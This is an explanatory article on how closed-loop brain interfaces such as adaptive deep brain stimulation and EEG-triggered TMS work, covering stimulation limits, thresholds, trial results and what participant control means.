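# Safeguards preserving participant control in closed-loop AI brain interfaces

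## How closed-loop AI brain interfaces work and what control of them means

A closed-loop brain interface measures a person's brain activity and uses the measurement to choose its next action, either on the brain itself or on a device the person is using. Some are medical treatments. One implant for epilepsy monitors the brain's surface for the electrical pattern that precedes a seizure and responds with a short burst of current. Newer implants for Parkinson's disease raise and lower their current as activity deep in the brain changes. Other systems exist only in laboratories, where researchers time magnetic pulses to a brain rhythm or look for treatments for depression. With conventional "open-loop" stimulators, a clinician chooses the strength and frequency of the pulses, and the device repeats them day and night until someone changes the settings.

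In a closed-loop interface, an algorithm does part of the clinician's work while no clinician is present. Treatment can then adjust to the participant's needs from moment to moment, but the participant, whether a patient or a research volunteer, lives with a stream of small adjustments to their brain that no person made individually. Researchers respond with safeguards such as limits on the stimulation current, explanations, off switches and consent procedures. The value of each safeguard depends on which part of the loop it acts on and on what we mean by a person being in control.

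### One turn of the loop

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease is the clearest example. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain, often in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement, and connects them to a pulse generator in the chest. Continuous DBS delivers pulses at a fixed setting. Adaptive DBS also records the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of many neurons near the electrode, through contacts beside the stimulating one. It closes the loop by adjusting the stimulation in response. *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* distinguishes adaptive implants from "sensing-enabled" ones, which may record without changing the stimulation.

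The algorithm needs the raw voltage recording reduced to something simpler, usually a single number. In Parkinson's disease that number tends to come from the beta band, oscillations of 13 to 30 times a second, because strong beta activity goes along with slowness and stiffness. *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* describes one such method in full. The researchers filtered the signal to a 6 Hz slice of the beta band chosen for each participant, squared it, and joined the peaks with straight lines to get an envelope, a curve that follows the strength of the oscillation. They then measured how long each burst of beta activity kept the envelope above a personal cut-off. Stimulation increased when the current burst had lasted longer than the participant's duration threshold and decreased when it was shorter.

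That last step involves two operations. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review of the field, Lu and Miao (2026) distinguish decoding, which estimates the state of the brain, from control, which selects an action based on that estimate. An interface can therefore misread the brain, or read it correctly and respond badly, and a safeguard against one failure may do nothing to prevent the other.

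The current then changes the tissue's activity, and the changed activity becomes the next input. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* treats the brain region as the process, the field potential as its output, and the implant as the controller that adjusts the current. A thermostat has the same structure, but it directly measures what its owner cares about, while the implant measures beta activity as a stand-in for the symptom. Lu and Miao point out that beta activity also varies with movement, attention and arousal. Its relation to the symptom can drift over months as the disease advances or the tissue around the electrode changes. Some patients have no stable beta signal.

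The loop's speed depends on its design. For adaptive DBS with one intervention threshold (the signal level at which the system changes its stimulation), *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson’s disease?* gives an interval of 100 milliseconds between signal estimates, an onset time of 200 to 500 milliseconds before the current begins to change, and a ramp of about 250 milliseconds. Designs with an upper and a lower threshold change the current over minutes, so that it follows the rise and fall of the patient's medication. Lu and Miao list a delay of only 100 to 300 milliseconds for two-threshold systems. The two figures are compatible if Lu and Miao's is the time the loop needs to react and the figure in minutes is the time the current takes to change.

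In a 2026 trial described in Neuroscience News' *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Fixes Parkinson’s Walking Gait*, Kenneth Louie and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used a faster loop, programming implants in five patients to adjust stimulation within fractions of a second, in time with each step. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head induces a brief current in the brain beneath it, can require even finer timing. Researchers record brain waves through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and aim each pulse at a chosen point in a wave that lasts about a tenth of a second. *State-Dependent Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Synchronized with Electroencephalography* explains that the signal arrives late, so the computer must forecast the brain's present state.

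Nobody can approve adjustments one by one at such speeds. In *Correcting the Brain?*, an analysis of neurotechnology in psychiatry, Rainey and Erden (2020) likewise observe that holding a neural state in place is too fine-grained a task for a person to manage. Human control of a closed loop therefore has to apply to the rule the algorithm follows, the limits within which it acts, and whether it runs at all.

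### Fixed rules, refitted models and online learning

Most approved AI brain interfaces do not learn from their users, although the name suggests that they do. They follow a fixed rule, with thresholds set by hand, that stays the same until a person changes it. In Lu and Miao's comparison of applications, the approved epilepsy implant is triggered by a threshold, and adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease uses two. Medtronic's Percept, an approved implant for Parkinson's disease, follows this kind of rule, as do the devices in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), the pivotal trial that tested adaptive stimulation in patients' homes.

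A simple rule can still treat a disease well. Lu and Miao cite a median fall in seizures of 82 percent after three years among 324 users of the epilepsy implant. A fixed rule still relies on human judgement, made in advance. In the single-threshold designs, a clinician looks at the patient's recording, picks out the most prominent peak and sets the threshold by what *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* describes as subjective judgement. The threshold becomes less suitable over time, so patients have to come back for retuning. This arrangement has an advantage for control, because anyone who knows the thresholds and the current readings can work out what the device will do.

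A second design lets an algorithm learn, but only while it is disconnected from the patient. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, built such a system at Duke University for four patients with research implants. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the behaviour that maximises a reward, a number defined by its designers. Earlier controllers of this type for DBS had run only on computer models of the brain. At each monthly visit the team collected data with the latest controller. Between visits they trained new controllers on everything recorded so far, used those records to estimate how well each would perform, and chose only the most promising for the next visit. The learned controllers relieved symptoms about as well as continuous DBS and used significantly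 less energy. The study tested them on only four patients under supervision in a clinic, so it cannot show how they would behave over years at home. The schedule matters more for participant control, because it gives a person time to inspect a new controller, and reject it or keep the old one, before it is used on the patient.

In online learning, the algorithm changes its own rule during use, based on the results of its earlier actions, so the system a participant faces at the end of a session may differ from the one they agreed to at the start. Few experiments of this kind have been done in humans. In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an algorithm learn over 400 trials when to deliver magnetic pulses to volunteers' brains. *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop regulation of cardiovascular system with vagus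 nerve stimulation* mentions earlier studies in patients that searched automatically for deep brain stimulation settings to reduce rigidity or tremor, some under safety constraints. Those programs learned from responses, but they tried to improve bodily symptoms that an observer can check.

Much of the rest is simulation or animal research. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease* tested its controller on a computer model. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* tested its program in six rats that had to switch between rules in a task. After every trial, the program added the rat's reaction time to its data, refitted a statistical model of how reaction time depended on stimulation strength, and chose the next strength to try. In all six rats, it settled on a strength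 that shortened reaction times. The experiment was small, but it shows that an algorithm can already tune stimulation by its effect on cognitive control, which a human participant would need to judge the algorithm.

Researchers blur these differences by using the terms inconsistently. Lu and Miao treat "adaptive", "responsive" and "closed-loop" as synonyms. Humaidan and colleagues reserve "closed-loop" for systems that adapt to the outcome of their own stimulation, and they call a system open-loop if it only waits for a chosen brain state and then stimulates. Their stricter definition excludes most EEG-triggered magnetic stimulation. In *From Oscillations to Brain States*, Null, Mongiardini and colleagues (2026) found that the vast majority of the studies they reviewed triggered pulses at a phase defined in advance, and that most protocols keep the strength, frequency and number of pulses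 fixed throughout. The broader definition suits a discussion of control better, because a system that responds to a fixed cue from the brain already acts without anyone approving each stimulation.

### Loops inside and outside the skull

Adaptive DBS, responsive stimulation for epilepsy and EEG-triggered magnetic stimulation all count as loops inside the skull because their output goes directly into brain tissue, which matters more here than their hardware. The magnetic coil sits outside the head, but its effect reaches the brain without passing through the person's eyes, ears or hands.

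In the other family, the output goes to something in the world. A decoder reads the person's attempt to move or speak from their brain activity and drives a cursor, a robotic limb or a synthetic voice, and the person perceives and responds to the result. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural interfaces, describes a speech device by Francis Willett and colleagues that reads the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. It processes the signal in 50-millisecond steps and produces sentences at 62 words a minute. About 24 percent of the words are wrong, which is a high error rate, but the user of a speech device can see or hear a wrong word, compare it with the one they meant, and try again.

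In the ethics article *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) write that a prosthesis or wheelchair may need its user to form an intention before anything happens, while a loop inside the skull generally needs no mental participation. The user of such a loop therefore has no intended result to compare with the actual one, and may not know that the device has acted.

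The two families overlap. Some stroke rehabilitation systems detect a patient's attempt to move a paralysed limb and then move the limb with an exoskeleton, which the patient can watch. Others respond to the same attempt by stimulating nerves. The useful test for distinguishing the families is whether the participant can perceive an error before it changes the state in which they perceive it.

### What participant control consists of

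"Control" in ordinary speech covers several powers, and a participant can have some without the others. For example, a button that switches the device off lets them stop it, but gives them no say over its goal or how strongly it acts while it is on. At least four of these powers matter here.

The most basic form of control is the power to stop the system. Another is the power to adjust it, for instance by asking for less current on a day when speech is slurred. Rainey and Erden consider DBS for Parkinson's disease fairly untroubling largely because users can often do both.

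Participants rarely set the algorithm's goal, that is, which quantity it should raise or lower. In the Duke trial, the researchers chose the goal, which was to save energy without losing relief. Patients rated each session on a scale from 1 to 10, and the method for comparing controllers took such ratings into account. This gave patients some influence over the choice of controller, but they could not choose a different goal, such as clearer speech with more tremor.

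The last power, remaining the author of one's decisions, is the hardest to define. A person has it if their decisions come from their own reasons and values, and they can still revise those decisions when the reasons change. A stimulator could weaken this power by changing how the person weighs considerations, even without altering the off switch, the settings or the official goal.

The same remote control can give a patient less control over a device that regulates mood than over one that suppresses tremor. A patient with tremor can see that their hand is steady, notice if their speech begins to slur, and turn the current down. They keep all the powers of control, or nearly all, since DBS can have cognitive side effects too. For mood, Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient who consents to an implant that will ease her depression in roughly the way her antidepressants did. After months of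 learning, its algorithm instead stimulates her brain's reward circuits. This prevents the depressive episode but leaves her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. She can still press the off button, but her authorship of the decision whether to press it is weaker than before.

The case is invented, and there is little actual experience with implants of this type. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* screened 583 articles and found five qualifying studies, each with one to five participants. That is too few to estimate how often a mood device would behave like this one. The example still shows that the powers are separable.

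Rainey and Erden raise a related worry by comparing closed loops to driving. A driver who regrets setting out can turn back, but the user of a loop that maintains a mental state made a choice when the system was calibrated, and the algorithm has continually reinforced that choice since. This argument applies to loops that act on the state of mind in which the user would form a wish to turn back, but not to closed loops in general. Rainey and Erden contrast DBS with a human in charge to software-run loops without one, but adaptive implants for Parkinson's disease are software-run loops too, and they can come with an off switch that lets the user turn back.

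The imagined patient has less self-control after the change than before it, whether or not the device counts as part of the patient. One might object that nobody's decisions come from pure reasons anyway. Tesink and colleagues quote the philosopher Walter Glannon, who holds that sharing control with an implant is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of one's own brain. They also consider the view that a closely integrated device becomes part of its user and so could not violate the user's rights. These views may be right, but the implant, unlike unconscious processes, pursues a target that an engineer selected.

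The four powers are distinct from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being the one who causes an action. People can feel less in control than they are, or more. Tesink and colleagues describe a Parkinson's patient whose implant helps her move better, and so do more, but who feels alienated from the device and therefore less like the source of her movements. Conversely, a dummy button would make some people feel that they could stop or adjust a device they could not influence at all. Someone whose implant times its current to their steps may feel entirely responsible for walking without ever having had a say in what the implant optimises. The euphoric patient may also feel more decisive than she has in years. A questionnaire about feeling in control is useful, but it cannot replace checking whether the person has the four powers.

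### From a problem to a safe state

When a problem arises, a safeguard works only if someone notices the problem, someone decides to act, the system carries out that decision, and the participant reaches a safe state.

The problem may be an outdated threshold, an algorithm that achieves the wrong goal, or a misreading, such as when movement contaminates the signal. Such problems are hard to notice when the device acts within a fraction of a second and the only sign is a change in how someone feels. Tesink and colleagues observe that patient and doctor may both be physically able to switch a device off but unable to tell that they should, because its choices and their side effects are largely opaque to both. The doctor may learn of an effect only after it has happened.

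Deciding takes sound judgement and the authority to act on it. This step could happen earlier, by requiring a doctor's approval before the algorithm tries anything new. Tesink and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when stimulation must prevent a seizure or an acute episode, because waiting could harm the patient. Their objection applies less to a system that learns slowly over weeks. Obeying is an engineering requirement. An override, meaning any human action that stops, pauses or replaces what the algorithm is doing, must reach the device and take precedence over the algorithm.

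Turning stimulation off is not always the safe way to stop a closed-loop system. *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* includes results from one patient whose feet tended to freeze while stepping in place. The patient froze for 67.7 percent of the time with the stimulator off, 2.3 percent under continuous deep brain stimulation (DBS), and 1.5 percent under adaptive DBS. A stop button that cut the current would have brought the freezing back, even though it worked as designed. Returning the implant to continuous DBS, a fixed and previously tested setting, would have kept freezing almost as low as under adaptive DBS.

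## Intervention thresholds and stimulation limits in adaptive implants

Clinicians restrict in advance what an adaptive implant can do, because no one can check its adjustments as they happen. In Medtronic's Percept, they set the intervention thresholds and, separately, the stimulation limits, which are the minimum and maximum current the implant can deliver.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Percept's adaptive feature for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) explains that Percept implants already contained the adaptive program in disabled form, so clinicians can enable it without surgery in patients who already have the device. The program changes only the amplitude, the strength of the current in milliamperes (mA), and leaves the shape of the pulses the same.

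### Two update rules

The implant measures local field potential power in a 5 Hz band that the clinician places between 8 and 30 Hz. This range extends below the beta band, into the alpha band, because some patients have their clearest signal there. In the off-medication data from the trial protocol *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024), clinicians picked an alpha peak in 31 of the 100 brain hemispheres with a usable peak.

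Call the measured power P, the present amplitude A, and the lower and upper stimulation limits L and U. Let u and d be the size of one small step up or down. In simplified form, single-threshold mode compares P with one threshold, T:

- If P is above T, A becomes min(U, A + u).
- If P is below T, A becomes max(L, A − d).

Dual-threshold mode has a lower threshold T₁ and an upper threshold T₂, with a zone between them where nothing changes:

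- If P is above T₂, A becomes min(U, A + u).
- If P is between T₁ and T₂, A stays as it is.
- If P is below T₁, A becomes max(L, A − d).

The terms "min" and "max" are the safeguard. Whatever P does, A cannot leave the range from L to U.

Each rule also has three timing parameters. The onset time is how long P must stay beyond the threshold before the current changes. The ramp time sets how fast the current changes. The blanking time is a brief period after each change when the implant discards its own readings, because a change in stimulation can disturb them.

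| Parameter | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Onset time in the trial protocol | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | 1.2 to 2 seconds |
| Onset time the approved device allows | 0 to 30 seconds | 0 to 6 minutes |
| Default ramp up | 250 milliseconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Default ramp down | 250 milliseconds | 5 minutes |
| Default blanking time | 550 milliseconds | 2 seconds |

With a ramp of a quarter of a second, single-threshold mode works almost like a switch between the stimulation limits L and U. It is meant to cut short the long beta bursts that accompany symptoms. Dual-threshold mode makes smaller changes that often reverse before the current reaches either limit. In single-threshold mode, a threshold crossing in one hemisphere also changes the stimulation in the other, and may increase it. Stanslaski and colleagues explain that Medtronic's engineers chose this because blanking the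 opposite hemisphere after each change could otherwise leave it with too little stimulation.

### When the signal is wrong

In this example, a patient's implant is in dual-threshold mode, with current limits of 2.0 and 3.0 mA and signal thresholds of 100 and 200 units. The ramp times are the defaults, and all other numbers are invented. The patient's medication is working, the true signal is 80 units, and the current is correctly at 2.0 mA. Electrical noise from the patient's movements then adds 170 units, so the implant measures 250.

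The current now climbs by 0.4 mA a minute, rising from 2.0 mA to the 3.0 mA limit in two and a half minutes, and stays there for as long as the noise continues. If the noise lasts an hour, the patient spends about 57 minutes at the limit, and the current takes another five minutes to come down. The energy delivered is proportional to the square of the current, so the patient receives 2.25 times as much at 3.0 mA as at 2.0 mA if the other settings stay the same.

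Without the clinician's limit, a current rising at the same rate would reach 25.5 mA, the most the device can be programmed to deliver, in just under an hour. The limit has prevented that, but it has not revealed the mistake. The rule does not test whether P reflects brain activity, and the implant's record of high power followed by rising current looks just like a real return of symptoms.

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) report that in one of eight patients with Percept implants at the Charité hospital in Berlin, measured beta power rose during walking, mostly because of movement artefacts, and the stimulation current rose with it. Busch and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much medication or stimulation can cause. The movements produce noise, the implant treats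 the noise as beta activity and raises the current, and the extra current makes the movements worse. This repeats until the current reaches its upper limit.

The Berlin team found the fault by having the patient walk in the clinic while they watched the signal. They made errors less likely by switching to the sensor on the less noisy side and lengthening the onset time to 3.6 seconds. They also lowered the upper limit, which made any errors less harmful.

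Percept's averaging, onset times and slow ramps filter out brief artefacts, but not one that lasts an hour. The clinician's software also looks for heartbeat and movement noise during setup. If a person has a second implant, a Percept could sense its pulses and respond to them as if they came from the brain. To prevent this, the FDA relies on labelling that tells clinicians not to use adaptive stimulation in anyone with more than one implanted stimulator.

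The upper limit also has to be tolerable at the times when an error is likely to raise the current to it. Clinicians normally determine the limit while the patient is off medication and needs the most current, but the same amplitude can be too much an hour after a dose. Busch and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to test the upper limit while the patient is on medication as well, at least until they have ruled out such mismatches.

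### Who chooses the numbers

In the protocol of Stanslaski and colleagues, the clinician first sets upper and lower limits on the stimulation current. The upper limit is the highest safe constant current that controls symptoms with as few side effects as possible when the patient is off medication. The lower limit is the lowest constant current that controls symptoms when the patient is on medication. Earlier experiments had let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them patients' symptoms sometimes returned.

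The clinician then uses the current limits to set the thresholds. For dual-threshold mode, the clinician holds the current at its lower limit for 30 seconds and uses the average signal as the upper threshold. The average signal at the upper limit becomes the lower threshold, because more current usually means less beta activity. For single-threshold mode, the clinician takes one reading with no current and one at the upper limit, and the default threshold lies 75 percent of the way between them. The clinician then watches the loop run for five minutes while the patient moves, and corrects the settings once the medication takes effect.

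A 30-second recording in a clinic may not represent a patient's beta power at home. The Berlin team instead recorded beta power for several days and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime values, as Medtronic recommends. For one patient, they had only clinic recordings. The resulting thresholds were too high, so the current stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had symptoms.

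The range a clinician sets is much narrower than the range the hardware allows. In the trial, according to the FDA, the average gap between the upper and lower limits was 0.8 mA in single-threshold mode and 0.9 mA in dual-threshold mode. Among the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation, it was 0.58 mA. For those who kept the same stimulating contact, the upper limit was on average 0.23 mA above their old fixed current. The narrow range keeps the possible harm small, and the algorithm makes modest corrections to a treatment that a clinician had already worked out.

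Medtronic also influences the settings through its defaults. Between 65 and 82 percent of the electrode leads in the trial kept the default ramp times, depending on the mode and the direction of the ramp. The company's engineers also helped with the first programming sessions in Berlin. Patients report symptoms and mark episodes on a handheld device so that clinicians can compare them with the recordings. The Berlin patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits (range 4 to 13), and one gave up because the visits seemed too much trouble for the likely benefit. Medtronic's *Scientific compendium BrainSense™ Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* gives an average of 4.1 visits for programming both modes in the trial.

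### How thresholds go out of date

When a clinician sets the thresholds by the percentile method, the signal is above the upper one for a quarter of the daytime, below the lower one for a quarter, and between them for half. If the values follow a bell curve and drift moves the whole curve up by two-thirds of a standard deviation, the signal will be above the upper threshold half the time and below the lower one only about 9 percent of the time. The default ramp also rises twice as fast as it falls, so the current will spend much of the day at or near its upper limit. More stimulation should push the signal back down somewhat, but only as far as the limit allows.

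Drift of this kind is common. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* reports that the distribution of beta power moved away from the thresholds after every recalibration, leaving patients with long periods of too little or too much stimulation. Over periods longer than a day, the fluctuations were large and showed no linear correlation, so a clinician cannot simply extrapolate last week's trend. In Berlin, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 hemispheres at the first follow-up visit. In three hemispheres, changes over several days repeatedly made the thresholds unsuitable again after the team had corrected them.

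Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, lowers beta activity, so beta thresholds that suit one dose may not suit another. The ADAPT-PD trial kept medication as stable as possible while comparing adaptive stimulation modes. Outside the trial, patients change their doses as the disease advances, so a new prescription can make the thresholds unsuitable even when nobody has changed the implant's settings.

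Sleep also makes it harder to set a threshold. Beta power usually falls at night, and a threshold that is too high may fail to bring the current back up in the morning. The Berlin patients' early problems included long periods of poor movement after waking and painful muscle contractions at night. But in home recordings described in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, power rose at night in 14 percent of recordings from the subthalamic nucleus and 26 percent of those from the globus pallidus, the two brain regions that surgeons usually target in Parkinson's disease. The researchers suggest that these rises may mark the return of abnormal activity, in which case more current at night could be the right response, but nobody can tell from the threshold alone whether they do.

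The signal also changes more slowly after surgery and as the disease progresses. *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power* followed 33 patients for up to 44 months. The beta peak grew taller during the first three months, and its frequency shifted substantially in some hemispheres at every stage. Percept tracks a fixed frequency band, and Medtronic acknowledges that its long-term recordings can miss such shifts. The spatial pattern along the electrode was more stable, so the signal remains a good guide to where to stimulate even when the settings that control how much to stimulate are outdated.

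### The ADAPT-PD trial

Most of the evidence on how these rules perform outside the clinic comes from the ADAPT-PD trial. Medtronic, which makes the implant, sponsored the trial. Several people who wrote its protocol, including Stanslaski, work for the company. An independent committee advised on safety. Three of the 12 investigators disclosed significant payments, but the FDA found no reason to doubt the data because of them.

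The trial enrolled 85 people at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All already had an implant and were doing well on continuous stimulation. The main results come from a primary cohort of 68, while the other 17 received current steered to one side of the electrode. Participants spent a month on their usual settings, then clinicians took up to two months to set up and adjust both adaptive modes. Those who found both acceptable used each for 30 days in random order, knowing that their stimulation was adaptive but not which mode was active. Afterwards they could continue in their preferred mode for about ten months.

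Participants recorded their condition in a diary every half hour. The primary endpoint was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, meaning the hours in which they could move well. Adaptive stimulation succeeded for a participant if it reduced this time by no more than two hours a day compared with continuous stimulation. The trial's original margin was one standard deviation of the participants' own results. The FDA's reviewers objected that this made each person's threshold for success depend on everyone else's data, which undermined the planned statistical test. The two-hour margin is stricter, but the FDA treats the results as descriptive because the margin was set after the fact.

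| Result in the primary cohort | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Met the endpoint | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Met it, counting those who had rejected the mode during adjustment | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Change in good "on" time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Change in "off" time per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
| Change in stimulation energy | −15% | −13% |
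| Preferred this mode to continuous stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |
| Preferred continuous stimulation | 7 of 33 | 4 of 40 |

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, the trial's main report in *JAMA Neurology*, gives the same success rates, rounded to 79 and 91 percent. It concludes that both modes met the goal of success in at least half the participants and reports no significant difference between the modes.

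The endpoint is lenient because a participant could lose nearly two hours a day and still count as a success, even though the FDA regards a gain of one hour a day as clinically significant. The main analysis also left out people who had tried a mode and found it unacceptable, 8 of 43 for single threshold and 6 of 46 for dual threshold. Counting them as failures lowers the single-threshold success rate to 64.2 percent, with a lower confidence bound of 46 percent, which is below the original goal of 50 percent. The dual-threshold result is stronger, and the average gains in movement in that mode were large enough to matter to patients. But all participants had continuous stimulation first and knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation, so expectation or the passage of time may explain part of the gain. The FDA concluded that the trial supported adaptive stimulation as a reasonable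 option for carefully selected patients but could not establish that it works better than continuous stimulation.

The energy saving was smaller than in early studies. The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* attributes reported savings of about 40 percent to short laboratory experiments with few patients. Sensing also uses power, and typical battery life fell slightly in single-threshold mode even though the implant delivered less current.

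Stimulation-related adverse events were most common while clinicians were setting up adaptive stimulation, affecting 39 of 70 participants, compared with 4 of 85 before it began. The trial counted complaints that led to reprogramming as adverse events, which raises the number, but participants were still reporting problems. The most common problems were worse Parkinson's symptoms, dyskinesia and tremor. Adverse events affected 17 of 60 participants during the evaluation and 17 of 59 during the following ten months. Reprogramming, changing modes or temporarily pausing adaptation resolved most events.

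Few of the adverse events were psychiatric. The FDA lists one case each of apathy, depressed mood and slowed thinking, and three of insomnia, after adaptive stimulation began. This is reassuring about participants' ability to judge their own treatment, but the trial excluded people with more serious depression and did not measure participants' sense of agency.

The *JAMA Neurology* report found no serious device-related events through the long-term follow-up. The FDA's data also cover an optional extension and include one participant whose fall and spinal fracture count as serious device events. One participant died during the extension, for reasons the investigators judged unrelated to the implant.

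Of the 85 people in the trial, 34 left, 25 of them before the evaluation began. Twelve left because they had no adequate signal or the algorithm could not be set up for them, and six because they did better on continuous stimulation. Others left because of travel, stress or reluctance to go without medication for the tests.

Of the 45 people in the primary cohort who entered the evaluation, 44 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation. Medtronic tells doctors that 98 percent "preferred" it. Asked directly in a questionnaire, 67 percent of participants preferred single-threshold mode to continuous stimulation, and 70 percent preferred dual-threshold mode. The 98 percent figure is a different measure, because going back to continuous stimulation meant leaving the study, and people who disliked both adaptive modes had already left.

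Participants' choices between the modes may be more informative about control. Of 28 participants who had tried both and gave an answer, 11 preferred dual threshold and 10 single threshold. In a conference abstract, the Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart reported that 27 people continued with dual threshold and 17 with single threshold, but ten had been able to evaluate only the dual mode and five only the single one. Neither mode suits everyone, and the trial's average result would have been a poor guide to which one each participant preferred.

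### Whose range it is

A stimulation limit protects the participant equally well against errors of any cause, including noise, an outdated threshold or a badly designed rule, because it restricts the current regardless of how the algorithm selected it. For the same reason, it can also constrain an algorithm that learns. Participants can understand the limit without knowing anything about signal processing, and they can feel the highest permitted current in the clinic before agreeing to use that limit at home.

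However, a few minutes in a clinic cannot show what a week at that current would be like. Percept's limits restrict the strength of stimulation but not its duration, whereas some implants for depression cap the daily dose. The ramp time, rather than these limits, restricts how quickly the current changes. This matters because patients in an early study felt tingling that depended on how fast the current rose or fell.

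The limits also depend on the clinician's opinion of what a good result is. The clinician has to decide how much tremor is too much when setting the lowest current, and weigh better movement against slurred speech when setting the highest. One Berlin patient's tremor returned at the lower limit, so the team raised that limit from 2.2 to 2.4 mA. The same change could have been a mistake for a patient who cared more about speech.

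Participants in ADAPT-PD could reject a mode, choose between modes, pause adaptation and leave the trial. Their reports influenced the thresholds and limits, but clinicians chose the values. Outside trials, Percept's patient controller likewise allows adjustments only within a range the clinician has set. A patient who wants less current than that range allows has to persuade the clinician to lower the minimum.

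## Constraining algorithms that learn during an experiment

A clinician who sets the limits of an adaptive implant knows the rule it will follow within them. But when an algorithm learns during an experiment, nobody knows the rule in advance, because it depends on how the participant's brain responds to stimulation. Researchers can still decide which actions the algorithm may choose from, what reward it is designed to increase, and how quickly its rule may change. A 2026 experiment at the University of Tübingen in Germany shows the benefits and shortcomings of restricting an algorithm to a short list of actions.

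### The Tübingen experiment

Humaidan and colleagues describe their study as the first to use closed-loop EEG-TMS in humans, which they define strictly as a system that adapts to the results of its own pulses. The 25 participants were healthy, right-handed adults with an average age of 29. Each had two magnetic coils placed against the head. One coil stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps to start movements. Six milliseconds later, the other stimulated the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. The second pulse made a muscle in the right hand twitch, and electrodes on the skin measured the muscle's electrical response in millivolts (mV). A larger response to the same pulse means that the path from cortex to muscle has become more excitable.

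The algorithm controlled only when each pair of pulses arrived relative to the mu rhythm, an oscillation of about ten cycles a second over the motor areas. The researchers divided the cycle into eight equal phases, and the algorithm could target any of them. They fixed almost everything else: they positioned the coils using brain scans, set each coil's strength from the participant's own muscle responses, and spaced the pulse pairs two to three seconds apart.

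The Tübingen algorithm learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each available action will bring. The algorithm takes an action, compares the reward it receives with the estimate, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Actions that turn out well get higher estimates, so the algorithm chooses them more often. It started with a random phase and had 400 trials, in ten blocks of 40. In separate sessions at least a week apart, the goal was either to raise the hand response or to lower it. A third kind of session used random phases and no learning.

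The two rewards were:

- Increase: reward = current average response − 1.5 × baseline average
- Decrease: reward = 0.7 × baseline average − current average response

For a participant with a baseline of 1.0 mV, they work out like this:

| Current average response | Reward in Increase | Reward in Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mV | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 mV | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.6 mV | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3.0 mV | +1.5 | −2.3 |

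The factors 1.5 and 0.7 do not act as targets, because the reward keeps increasing after a response passes them. If 1.5 times baseline is 1.5 mV, for example, a response of 3.0 mV earns far more than one of 1.6 mV. The baseline stays the same through a session, so the factor shifts the reward of every phase by the same amount and does not change how the phases rank. To hold responses at 1.5 times baseline, the team would have needed a reward that decreased above that level.

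### Results during the session and half an hour later

Over the ten blocks, the algorithm learned to target its eventual preferred phase more often. That phase was on the rising part of the wave in 19 of 29 Increase sessions and on the falling part in 14 of 22 Decrease sessions, which fits earlier experiments in which researchers chose the phase themselves.

The team then tested the learned phase directly, immediately after learning and again 30 minutes later. The percentages below are converted from the study's log-scale estimates.

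| Session type | Response just after learning | Response 30 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 38% above baseline | 33% above baseline |
| Decrease | 11% below baseline, not significant | 38% above baseline |
| Random phases | no significant change | no significant change |

Just after learning, responses differed significantly between the Increase and Decrease sessions, as the team had hoped. Half an hour later, the difference was gone and responses had risen in both. The rise after the Decrease sessions was as large as any the algorithm had produced when set to increase responses.

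Connectivity, meaning how closely the activity of two brain areas keeps in step, followed a different pattern. Thirty minutes after Increase sessions, the two stimulated areas were more strongly connected than before, as were most of the other pairs of movement areas the team examined. After Decrease sessions, connectivity trended downward but did not change significantly. The data therefore don't fully support the abstract's description of long-term increases and decreases, also because the team took no measurements beyond half an hour. The team did not test whether the changes affected how participants moved.

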